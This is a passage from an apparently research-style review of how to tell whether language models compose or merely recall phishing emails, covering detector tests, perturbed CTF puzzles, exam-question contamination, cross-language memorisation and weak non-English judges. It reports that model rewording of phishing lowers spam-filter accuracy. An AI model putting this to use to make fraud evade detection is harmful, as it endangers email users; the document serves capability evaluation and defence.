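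With this method, 84.8% of the emails scored 6 or more. The share was 21.4% for Llama without the extra training and about 80.6% for Llama trained on the known emails but without the second model's feedback. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from training on known phishing. Some of it may have come from the trained model refusing less often or following the format better, but scoring emails higher for resembling known phishing would produce the same pattern.

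The individual scores also suggest that familiar features helped ChatGPT recognise phishing. Emails that scored 8 or more had common phishing cues, such as alerts that demand immediate action. Those that scored 6 or 7 contained more specific details, such as transaction numbers, and ChatGPT was less certain that they were phishing.

PEEK's results are limited evidence that the model can come up with new phishing topics. Most of its emails covered the same banking and business topics as the known ones. Clustering found three further topics (deliveries, failed bank logins and university services), but the researchers had put topic keywords in the prompts, so the model did not come up with these topics unaided. Deliveries may not have been new to the model either. *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) drew on two of the same collections as PEEK, and it includes an original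 email about confirming a shipping fee. Delivery emails may have been present in PEEK's collections but too rare to form their own cluster.

PEEK also used an outlier-detection algorithm to find 945 generated emails with unusual wording. About 43% of these combined at least five persuasion techniques, compared with 18% of the ordinary phishing emails. This is some evidence that these emails depart from known attacks. But they were selected for being unusual, so they don't represent the model's typical output, and an email can combine many familiar techniques without containing a new story.

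A model that had memorised the reference collection and returned one of its emails each time would score 1 on BLEU and ROUGE-1, and its text would probably have low perplexity. A grader that looks for familiar cues would also pass it. A model that wrote a good email for an unfamiliar situation could do worse on all of these measures. When a study counts resemblance as quality, an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether a rise comes from better writing or more copying.

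Researchers can also make a set of AI-written emails resemble known phishing more closely by choosing which ones to keep. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) kept only 88 of about 300 generated emails, the ones the researchers judged realistic enough. Comparing those 88 with known phishing would partly measure the researchers' selection.

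Quality ratings can avoid this problem if the raters don't have to match anything. Pajola and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, invent companies and employees and then write emails to those employees. The resulting set, E-PhishLLM, has 16,616 emails in English, Italian and German, about half of them phishing. Thirty people rated a sample of phishing emails from 1 to 5 on how convincing, well written and realistic they were. The E-PhishLLM emails averaged 3.41, compared with 2.65 for Nazario, 1.57 for SpamAssassin and 1.45 for Enron, another old collection. The less dated emails did better here, but the raters knew every email was meant to be phishing. Good ratings also don't show that the model composed the emails without a template.

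### Detectors as a second instrument

Evaluators can also use a phishing detector to measure how much a new email differs from known phishing. If a detector trained on known phishing misses the email, the email probably lacks some of the features the detector relies on. Those features might be part of the attack itself, such as the request, or only part of its wording.

Afane and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone by having GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails from the Nazario set while keeping the topic and the request. Gmail's spam filter classified 96.8% of the test emails correctly before rewriting, 94.3% after a simple rewrite, and 88.0% when GPT-4o had also seen examples of rewritten emails. Half of the test emails were legitimate and the filter's results on those did not change, so its accuracy on the phishing emails must have fallen by almost 18 percentage points in the last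 case. These results are from 2024, and Gmail's filter has probably changed since, but they show that a detector can lose a lot of accuracy when only the wording of an attack changes.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of test with several rewriting methods. Each method started from the same 1,600 phishing messages, so differences in detection came from the rewriting. They measured detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. SecureNet, the strongest detector on human-written emails, scored 0.74 when the rewriting mainly replaced words with synonyms and 0.46 when a model rewrote the messages more freely.

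Part of the explanation may be that phishing emails written by models read more like ordinary email. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compared the words used in phishing and legitimate emails, giving more weight to words that were rare across the whole set. It found that AI-written phishing was closer to legitimate email than older phishing was. A detector that relies on clumsy or unusual wording would miss such an email even if it reused a twenty-year-old scam story.

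### New attacks or only new wording

E-PhishLLM is a harder case because GPT-4o-mini wrote its emails for new recipients instead of rewriting known ones. Pajola and colleagues tested detectors on the English part and reported F1, the harmonic mean of the share of phishing emails that a detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. Detectors trained on all eight older datasets in their experiments scored at most 0.75. Flagging every email as phishing would score about 0.69, so their training helped little on these emails.

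However, detectors also fail on old emails written by people. A simple detector trained on one collection from 2008 scored 0.98 on other emails from that collection but 0.32 on SpamAssassin. DistilBERT, a small language model, scored 0.46 on SpamAssassin after training on the other seven datasets, about what it would get by flagging every email. Low scores like these don't show that the emails contain a new kind of attack.

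Other results in the same paper, however, suggest that E-PhishLLM differs more from the older datasets than they differ from one another. The simpler detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.98 on whichever older dataset the researchers left out of training. But two of the collections appear in two versions, so a detector tested on one version had often trained on the other. The score of 0.98 is also hard to explain, because the same detector never exceeded 0.75 on that dataset when trained on only one of the others.

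General-purpose language models did much better on E-PhishLLM. Without special training, 12 of the 14 that Pajola and colleagues tried scored at least 0.8, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about 0.95. This is consistent with the emails making familiar requests in new wording, but a capable model might also recognise a new kind of attack by working out what the sender wants. The prompts used to generate the emails also specified properties such as the type of phishing and the identity to impersonate, so the researchers had supplied part of the plan.

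*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) presents *PhishFuzzer*, a set of emails that reuse templates by design. The researchers took 3,300 real emails, including legitimate ones and spam, and had a model write six variants of each with different organisations and lengths. They then had two language models classify the originals and the variants. Qwen-2.5-72B was less accurate on the variants than on the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was as accurate or up to 2 points better. An evaluator who used only Qwen's results would have thought the reused templates were somewhat new.

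Toth and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen the public collections in training, because it also did worse on private emails that had never been online. Gemini did about equally well on both, which suggests that the private emails were not simply harder. If they are right, contamination affects the detector as well as the writer. The detector would be recognising the original emails from memory, and its accuracy would drop on anything else, including a light rewrite.

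The choice of detector can matter as much as the emails. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same mixture of collections and tested them on the same held-out emails. Gemma 2 had an F1 score of 0.91, a Mistral model 0.84 and Llama 3.1 only 0.66. They attribute such failures partly to reliance on style and partly to wrong labels. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing emails written by a DeepSeek model, while another detector caught 87.8% of them. Depending on the detector, either very few or most of these emails appear to resemble known phishing.

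A drop in detection by itself is therefore weak evidence of a new attack. To make it more informative, an evaluator could first reword known phishing emails and measure how far detection falls across several detectors. If detection by the same detectors fell clearly further on a model's own emails of similar length and general style, new wording would be a less likely explanation. None of these studies made that comparison.

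### What a reference collection cannot rule out

An email that matches nothing in a reference collection may still match something in the training data. The known emails in the 2023 chatbot study are a tiny fraction of the millions that Park and colleagues collected from APWG in about a year. A larger collection would reveal more matches but couldn't rule out memorisation, because models may also have learned scams from web pages that no email collection includes.

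The opposite error, mistaking new text for memorised text, is becoming more likely as attackers use AI. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report in which 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed showed signs of AI use. Such signs are not proof, but a recent collection probably contains many emails that models wrote or polished. A new model's output may resemble these emails even if the model never saw them, because language models tend to write in similar styles.

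Evaluators could avoid this by using only emails from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but they would miss later changes in scams, such as the growing share of fake invoices with a phone number to call. If a model reproduced a recent invoice scam it had memorised, its email would then look original compared with the older ones.

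## Changing the scenario to see whether performance falls

In a perturbation test, the evaluator gives the model a task, changes details that do not affect its difficulty, and runs it again. This requires neither the training data nor a collection of known attacks. A model that has memorised the answer to a word problem about apples may fail when the apples become pears, while a model that works out the sum should do equally well on both versions.

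Most of the evidence comes from security puzzles, exam questions and code, where an answer is either right or wrong. Phishing messages are harder to test this way.

### Recalled answers and renamed puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the solver must find a secret string, the flag, hidden in a program or system. Many puzzles and their solutions are online, so a model might have memorised a flag. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, which require the solver to work out what a program does, usually without its source code. Of these, 27 came from picoCTF, a competition for school students, and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF collection.

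The researchers first asked each model for the flag with only the puzzle's description, and no files or tools. There is almost no way to work out a flag from the description alone, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave 2 of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%). It gave 25.9% at least partly, meaning its answer shared four or more consecutive characters with the flag. GPT-5 also reached 25.9% on partial matches, and Codex, an OpenAI model specialised in code, reached 18.5%, but neither gave a complete flag. On NYU-CTF, no model gave a complete flag, and partial matches were at most 3.3%.

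The exact matches are strong evidence of recall. The partial matches are weaker evidence, since a model could guess four characters if the flag contains a word related to the description. A model that fails to produce the flag may still have memorised how someone solved the puzzle.

The researchers then took the puzzles that three of the models had solved and, by hand, either renamed them or paraphrased their descriptions, leaving the programs unchanged. The table shows the share of these puzzles that each model solved again.

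| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, paraphrased | NYU-CTF, renamed | NYU-CTF, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Codex | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

The models still solved most of the challenges they had solved before the changes, and Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the models combine memorisation with real analysis. But performance fell most on NYU-CTF, where the models recalled almost nothing, and only a little on picoCTF, where recall was clearest. If memorisation explained the falls, they should have been larger on picoCTF.

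Chance probably explains part of the fall in scores. The models attempted each puzzle once, and the researchers re-ran only the puzzles that a model had solved, so scores could fall but not rise. A model with a 75% chance of solving each puzzle would fail about a quarter of its earlier successes on a second attempt, even if the puzzles were unchanged. Lucky solves were probably more common on NYU-CTF, where these three models solved fewer than half of the puzzles. The samples are also small, and Codex's fall of 18.8 points on renamed NYU-CTF puzzles is about 3 puzzles out of 16. Re-running the unchanged puzzles too would show how much of the fall is due to chance.

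The record of a run can also suggest that a model took a shortcut. Benkraouda and colleagues divided reverse engineering into eight steps and checked which ones each model completed. On NYU-CTF, the models recognised the program's core algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones. On picoCTF, the figures were 77% and 95%, so in 23% of successful runs the models found the flag without showing that they recognised the algorithm. They may have recalled the solutions, but easy puzzles often don't require a full analysis.

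### When the altered task is harder

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) altered the program itself. The researchers chose 16 puzzles written in Python that leading models could already solve, and produced 24 versions of each, including the original. The same method solves every version of a puzzle. They ran nine models in 13 configurations, with five attempts at each version, so chance affects the results less than in the re-runs of single solves.

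| Change to the program | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for all variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments | 64.0% |
| Both of these changes | 55.7% |
| Encrypted text and compressed code | 28.4% |

The altered programs took more work, which is enough to explain the lower scores without a large memory effect. The models made nearly twice as many tool calls on the version with redundant code as on the original. Across failed attempts, 97.9% ended because the model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% because it submitted three wrong flags.

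Renaming added almost no work, so that result is more useful as a test of memory. It suggests that the models did not depend on recognising names, but they may still have remembered the method, which would work on the renamed version too.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, measured this trade-off directly. They took ten models that had passed three checks for contamination, and then deliberately trained them on the test questions. This let them compare each model before and after it had seen the questions. They tried 20 ways of altering the questions, including translation, and scored each on two measures:

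fidelity = share of questions on which the uncontaminated model has the same result, right or wrong, on the original and altered versions

resistance = share of altered questions on which the model has the same result before and after training on the originals

Low fidelity means that the alteration changed the task. Low resistance means that having seen the originals still affects the results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the results after light contamination included these:

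| Alteration | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions on related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Replacing words with synonyms left the effect of contamination almost unchanged. Replacing the questions with new ones removed most of it, but changed the uncontaminated models' results on about a third of the questions. None of the 20 methods did well at both removing the effect and preserving the uncontaminated models' results. Heavy rewriting also introduced mistakes. For example, one rewrite limited a question about the voting age to the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

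### Masked exam questions

An evaluator can also hide part of a test question and ask the model to restore it. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this with 513 MMLU questions and six models. In one version, they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the hidden text. In the other, they removed a long word from the question.

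On average, the models restored 14.2% of the hidden options exactly and at least half the words in 45.8% of them. They restored 47.4% of the missing words. Reddy and Karmakar counted a question as memorised if the model restored at least half the words in the option or the exact missing word. On average, 72.5% of questions met this definition.

That figure is probably much too high. Anyone who knows some biology could fill in "photosynthesis" in a question about how plants use light to make sugar. If the visible options are 2, 4 and 6, 8 is an obvious guess for the hidden one. The researchers compared the results with random guessing, but a fairer baseline would be the same test on new questions that no model could have seen. Exactly recovering a long and unusual wrong option is better evidence, because knowing the subject doesn't reveal how an examiner worded a mistake.

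DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, partly restored 76.6% of the options, the highest share of any model, but never restored an option or a word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a sign that the model remembered concepts but not their wording. A fault in the test may be more likely, because every other model restored at least half of the missing words, and DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29% of ordinary questions correctly in a related experiment, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The scoring program may have misread its replies.

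The related perturbation experiment used 100 other MMLU questions. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and a version that described the main subject indirectly instead of naming it. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on its own paraphrases. The size of the effect is uncertain because the average fall on the indirect versions is 7.0 points in the breakdown by model but 11.5 in the breakdown by subject. The indirect versions also add a step, because the model has to identify the subject before it can answer.

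### Memorisation advantage in code models

The perturbation tests so far compare two or more versions and look at the total fall. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked for a sudden fall as the changes became stronger. They define a model's memorisation advantage as the difference between its performance on material it has seen and on similar material it has not:

memorisation advantage = |P(correct output given the seen input) − P(correct output given a similar unseen input)|

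Applying this definition directly requires knowing what the model saw in training. The researchers did not have the full training data, so they estimated the advantage from how sensitive the model was to changes in the input. They made five increasingly altered versions of each input by paraphrasing instructions or giving variables random names. They collected three answers per version and recorded the largest fall in performance from one version to the next.

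Two hypothetical models show why they used the largest single fall in score. Both score 90 out of 100 on the original version and 36 on the most altered one.

| | Original | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 88 | 40 | 38 | 37 | 36 | 48 |
| Model B | 90 | 79 | 68 | 57 | 46 | 36 | 11 |

The researchers expect a sudden fall like Model A's when a model relies on memorised material, which stops helping once the input no longer matches it. Model B's gradual decline suggests that it has real capability at the task and that each version is a little harder for it.

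Djiré and colleagues applied the measure to eight code models and 19 sets of test problems. Most models scored below 0.4 on most code-writing tests, but StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a test set included in its training data, so the measure detected real exposure there. StarCoder's training data also includes CodeContest, another of the test sets, but only APPS stood out in the model's code-writing results. The measure may therefore miss some exposure, or StarCoder may have memorised less of CodeContest.

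High sensitivity can also mean that the model never learned the subject well enough to cope with variation. All the models were more sensitive when writing tests for code than when writing code, perhaps because writing tests is harder.

Low sensitivity is ambiguous too. On CVEFixes, a public collection of security flaws that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data, every model's sensitivity was below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models learned general patterns, but they also say that a model may learn to tolerate small changes to an item if the training data contains many copies of it, without learning anything more general. Sensitivity can also be low because a model does badly on the original, which leaves its performance little room to fall.

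A model may have seen so many versions of a common phishing message, such as a fake delivery notice, that changing the company name does not lower its score. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that the model composed the message rather than recalling it.

### Moving the design to fraud

An evaluator could set a phishing test in an invented organisation, base it on an event after the model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends), or choose a recipient with an unusual job. Each change makes a memorised message less useful, though memorised text could still help in some ways.

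| Change | Why memory should help less | How it could still help |
|---|---|---|
| Invented organisation | No training text names it | A known story may fit any organisation |
| Event after the cutoff | No training text describes it | Scammers used similar events before |
| Unusual job | Few published attacks address it | A generic story may suit any employee |

The new details therefore need to make the familiar story wrong. In the overdue-book example, the usual note still fits if the library's name changes, but not if a flood closes the library. The flood is a better test of template reuse, but it makes the task harder, a trade-off that Sun and colleagues found with exam questions. Researchers use a related design in experiments on tailoring, where they swap details about the target.

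*Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) shows how researchers can build such a setting. The dataset contains workplace emails from an invented company, many of them in pairs of one legitimate and one phishing email with similar scenarios. Because such datasets can become formulaic, people repeatedly reviewed the model-written emails for duplication and plausibility. The researchers built the dataset to study phishing and its detection, but an evaluator could use similar matched scenarios to test recall. The evaluator would have to keep the invented company unpublished, since later models could train on published material. If a scenario used an event after the cutoff, the evaluator would also have to switch off web search and describe the event in the prompt.

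Scoring messages is harder than scoring puzzles, where a flag is right or wrong, because many different messages could work equally well. Asking a model for the flag also has no direct equivalent. The closest test is asking it to complete a known scam, which produced very little overlap in PsyScam.

Researchers usually rate messages on several criteria. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* uses yes-or-no questions, including whether an email reflects the target's circumstances, is persuasive, reads naturally and says clearly what to do. Separate scores can help show whether a model is filling in a template, because an unfamiliar scenario should then hurt the fit with the target's circumstances more than the grammar. An average could hide this difference. Raters may also find a message about an unusual job less convincing because they know little about the job, so a lower score might reflect the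 raters rather than the model.

### Comparing the fall with people's

An evaluator can estimate how much harder the new scenarios are by also giving them to people. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, used human scores to check that their altered puzzles were valid. The puzzles ask, for example, what "ijkl" becomes if "abcd" becomes "abce", and the altered versions use a scrambled alphabet. In a larger experiment, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave familiar and altered puzzles to 263 people and three GPT models. On altered versions of the simple puzzles, people's accuracy stayed high while the models' fell sharply. The models could usually name the next letter in the new alphabet, so the instructions had not simply confused them.

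However, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, found another explanation for the fall. A scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions in a list, which people found easy but language models of the time did badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did, so its difficulty had been with the counting rather than the analogy. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) still treats as open whether success on such puzzles reflects reasoning or learned patterns.

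Time limits can also distort the comparison. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) suggests that people may do worse under unfamiliar conditions when their time is fixed, but not necessarily when they have plenty. Human writers in a phishing test would need enough time to read and use the new details.

In an invented example, a model and a group of human writers both write messages for familiar and new scenarios, and raters score the messages out of 100 without knowing who wrote them.

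| Writer | Familiar scenarios | New scenarios | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| People | 70 | 60 | 10 |

(80 − 65) − (70 − 60) = 15 − 10 = 5

If the 10 points that people lost reflect the extra difficulty, familiarity may account for the other 5 of the model's 15 lost points. An evaluator who looked only at the model's results might have attributed all 15 to familiarity.

Economists call this subtraction difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, which here means that, without any advantage from familiarity, the model would have lost the same 10 points as people. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to measure memorisation during training, comparing a model's improvement at predicting passages it had trained on with its improvement on passages it had not. That comparison involved two sets of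 passages and a single model. People and language models differ in far more ways than the two sets of passages did, so the assumption is much less secure in a phishing test, as the trouble with counting shows.

The result also depends on whether the evaluator compares proportional changes in points scored or in points missed. People kept six sevenths of their score. If the model had done the same, it would have scored 68.6 on the new scenarios, and the 3.6 points between that and its actual score would be attributed to familiarity. People's missed points rose by a third, from 30 to 40. The same rise would take the model from 20 missed points to 26.7, a score of 73.3, and 8.3 points would be attributed to familiarity.

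| What the evaluator assumes would have matched | Left for familiarity |
|---|---|
| Points lost | 5.0 |
| Proportion of the score lost | 3.6 |
| Proportional rise in missing points | 8.3 |

*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that parallel trends holds on every such scale only under strict conditions, such as random assignment to the groups being compared, which is impossible when the groups are people and language models. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that the right scale is often not obvious. The evaluator should therefore choose one before seeing the results, or report several.

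The subtraction is also accurate only if familiarity gives human writers no advantage, and they have received scams too. If familiarity accounted for 4 of the 10 points they lost, the extra difficulty would account for only 6, leaving 9 of the model's 15 lost points to attribute to memory instead of 5. The estimate would also be too low if memory still helped the model in the new scenarios, because its score would fall less. A result of zero would therefore not show that the model composed its messages rather than recalling them.

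The 5 points could also be due to chance. If each of the four averages comes from 100 independent messages, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, then each average has a standard error of 20 ÷ √100 = 2 points, and the 5-point result has a standard error of √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 13, which includes zero. Narrowing the interval to about 3 to 7 would take 1,600 messages for each average.

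Even a precise estimate would explain only why the model's score fell. In this example, the model still outscores the human writers on the new scenarios, 65 to 60, which may matter more to an attacker than the reason for the fall.

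## Testing phishing ability in other languages

An evaluator can also keep the scenario the same and change the language. Most phishing text that researchers have collected is in English, so a model writing in a language with few samples should have little to copy. If its message is still good, the model probably composed it.

This argument assumes that phishing samples in the other language are rare. E-PhishLLM, the set that Pajola and colleagues generated, adds only Italian and German, and *A New English/Arabic Parallel Corpus for Phishing Emails* describes a significant shortage of Arabic collections. But a shortage of research collections doesn't mean that samples are rare on the web. Banks and police forces in other countries probably post samples to warn the public too, and a model could have memorised those.

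Languages also differ in how much text they have online. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission, reports that French accounts for 4.3% of the pages in a recent version of Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training. Models have much less Telugu or Kiswahili text to learn from, so a good email in either language is stronger evidence than a good French one that the model composed it rather than reproducing memorised text.

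The argument also assumes that what a model memorised in English doesn't carry over to other languages, but experiments with exam questions and translations suggest that it often does.

### Memorised content can cross languages

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated the questions and answers of three English tests into seven languages. They trained the models Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 on one translated test at a time until the models had memorised it, then tested them on the English original. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3, as the percentage of English questions it answered correctly.

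| English test | No extra training | Trained on Spanish version | Trained on Korean version | Trained on English original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.8 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 98.0 |
| MathQA (word problems) | 42.0 | 94.0 | 81.7 | 97.8 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 60.8 | 73.3 | 46.2 | 91.6 |

Scores rose in 35 of 42 cases across both models and all seven languages. All seven falls were on ARC Challenge, where Yao and colleagues suspect the translations were poor. European languages usually raised English scores more than Chinese, Japanese and Korean did, perhaps because they share more pieces of words with English.

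A check for copied text did not detect this contamination. Yao and colleagues gave Llama 3 the MMLU questions and measured how closely its continuation matched the real answer options. The match was 10% before the extra training, 73% after training on the English questions, and only 2 to 5% after training on translations. By this measure, the models trained on translations appeared less contaminated than the model that had not seen the test.

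The researchers had more success with a modified test that replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This should make the questions easier, because many of the new options are unrelated to the subject. The contaminated models struggled, since they had memorised every option as a correct answer. So their memorisation carried across languages and helped them answer the familiar questions, but it did not give them an understanding of those questions.

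Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, ran a similar experiment with Arabic. They trained four small models on English questions plus none, a tenth, half or all of the MMLU test in Arabic. All four models' English scores rose with each increase in the Arabic test data. Mistral's rose the most, from 57.7% to 69.0%, and Qwen's the least, from 55.3% to 58.1%. Two methods for detecting contamination in English mostly detected none.

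Some of these gains may come from practice with the format rather than from memory, because the models trained on more Arabic also had more training in total, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. Gemma's score rose only from 22.0% to 28.4% and stayed close to the level of guessing. Results were mixed on XQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a given passage, and Mistral's score fell by more than half after training on all the Arabic items.

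Both experiments also run in the opposite direction to a phishing test, where the worry is that a model memorised English text and uses it in another language. There is some evidence that this happens too. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Srivastava and colleagues in which models recalled memorised English text when prompted in other languages, including ones with little text online. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, invented facts learned in English also carried over to other languages.

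### Recalling a text from an unfamiliar request

A model can also memorise text in the language it is asked to write, and recall it when given a request it has never seen. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Bloomz, whose training data includes FLORES-200, a translation test with the same sentences in about 200 languages. The comparison model was Llama 3.1, which has no reported training on the test.

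Bloomz scored between 0.4 and 0.9 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, when it translated FLORES sentences into eight languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On other English texts, its translations into those three languages scored almost zero. It had memorised the FLORES sentences rather than learned to translate into those languages. It could also reproduce some of these sentences when the source was in Ewe or Maori, which it had not trained on.

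Rewording the source did not reliably prevent recall. In one comparison, Tan and colleagues reworded Vietnamese sentences in two ways and asked Bloomz to translate the results into Tamil. Llama's paraphrases had a BLEU overlap of 0.63 with the original Vietnamese, while the sentences Llama translated into Vietnamese from the Portuguese versions had an overlap of only 0.31. Even so, Bloomz's Tamil scored higher from the retranslated sentences (0.79) than from the paraphrases (0.62). The retranslated sentences kept the names of people and places, and the researchers suspected that these names triggered the memory.

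When the researchers replaced all the names, Bloomz's scores fell by 0.10 to 0.20 and Llama's by about 0.10 on average. Even a perfect translation would have lost points, because the researchers were still comparing the output with the original translations, which contain the old names. Only Bloomz's extra drop relative to Llama's is evidence of memorisation, and it is fairly small.

Given these results, a model could produce a good phishing email in another language without composing it, either by recalling a message in that language or by translating an English template. Translation is a real skill, but free tools already do it, so a translated template adds little to what an attacker could do with public material. The experiments don't show how often either happens, because the researchers made the models memorise the material or chose a model that already had. Outside these experiments,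 a model may have seen a particular scam only a few times among trillions of words.

### A Japanese test with 20 samples

In the study *PhishLLM*, published in March 2026, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui generated phishing emails in Japanese. They found no public collection of Japanese phishing, so they gathered 20 real emails by hand, leaving out any that seemed machine-translated. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), by training them a little further on these emails.

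After removing duplicates and nonsense, the researchers had 9,159 emails on five subjects: banking, social insurance, deliveries, tax and online payments. The paper doesn't list which model wrote which type, but its totals by type match its totals by model exactly.

| Models | Llama 3.2 | Mistral | Total | Matching type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the 20 emails | 3,116 | 2,454 | 5,570 | Phishing (5,570) |
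| Original | 1,867 | 1,722 | 3,589 | Legitimate (3,589) |

This implies that all the phishing came from the fine-tuned models and all the legitimate emails from the original ones. If so, the study doesn't test whether either model could write Japanese phishing before it saw the samples. The fine-tuned models might have composed the emails using general skills, reused English scams they already knew, or varied the 20 samples. The study has an average of about 280 phishing emails per sample, and Meléndez and colleagues do not report comparing the emails with the samples. To distinguish these explanations, they would have needed to give the original models the same phishing prompts and measure how much the fine-tuned models' emails overlap with the samples.

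The split also affects the second half of the study, in which the researchers trained detectors to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. The best detector reached 95% accuracy when half of its training emails were Japanese. But if different models wrote the phishing and legitimate emails, a detector could do well by recognising the fine-tuned models' style. The researchers also left in notes at the end of some emails saying that the message was only an example.

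Meléndez and colleagues conclude that the models can write highly convincing Japanese phishing, but no human readers formally evaluated the emails. Their own error analysis is evidence against that conclusion. The most common problems were bad grammar and phrases that no Japanese business would use, and some emails contained stray English words although the prompts were entirely in Japanese. Both models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these mistakes are a poor guide to what current models can do.

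### What adaptation involves

A message to readers in another country has to be grammatical, use the right level of politeness, refer to institutions that exist there, and give a reason for writing that makes sense locally. Meléndez and colleagues note that Japanese phishing often combines urgency with *keigo*, the polite and honorific forms that businesses use with customers. A library notice written to a member in the casual Japanese used between close friends would sound wrong even if every sentence was grammatical.

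The government testers had to change references to local institutions when they translated their own tasks. For the Hindi version, they replaced M-Pesa, a mobile payment service used in Kenya, with Airtel Money. They also replaced some references to IBANs, the account numbers used in international transfers, with references to UPI, India's instant payment system. Seah and colleagues say that the replacements were not always exact equivalents. Changing the name is not always enough, because a fraud that depends on how one payment system works may make no sense with another.

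What counts as a mistake also depends on the language. English words in a Japanese email looked like errors, but Hindi speakers often mix English into everyday and technical conversation. The testers found the models' Hindi too formal, so an email in pure, formal Hindi could read like a translation.

A model can get local details right even when it replies in the wrong language. When a task in Hindi required an invented identity, one model replied in English but still chose Indian names. A single score for quality in Hindi would hide the difference between its language and its local knowledge.

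Translating the test itself creates similar problems. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an earlier exercise covering ten languages, literal translations of prompts were not good enough, partly because they left English names in the middle of text in other languages. It recommends rewriting prompts for each culture, but warns that this makes it hard to keep them equivalent. As with altered scenarios, a lower score may then mean only that the task was harder.

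They also found that models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where these would seem impolite. An evaluator who counts refusals by looking for a direct "no" could record some of the indirect refusals as bad phishing emails.

### Judges are weaker outside English

Many evaluators use language models to grade output because human raters are slow and expensive. These models make more mistakes in languages other than English. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 170 legitimate and 9 phishing emails in English, and on the same emails translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. The table shows the share of legitimate emails that each model wrongly called phishing.

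| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi | Average of the three translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 43.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 raised 4 false alarms in English and about 41 per language in translation. That increase is too large to be chance, even with only 170 emails. The results for phishing are much less certain because there were only 9 phishing emails, so each one changes the detection rate by 11 percentage points. Claude caught 8 of the 9 in English and all 9 in each of the other languages, but this could mean only that it was more likely to label any translated email as phishing.

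Every non-English email in this test was a translation, so the judges may have been reacting to awkward phrasing rather than to the language itself. That would still be a problem, because a judge that mistakes clumsy translation for phishing could give a model a higher score for translating a template badly. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but evaluators would have to check this in each language.

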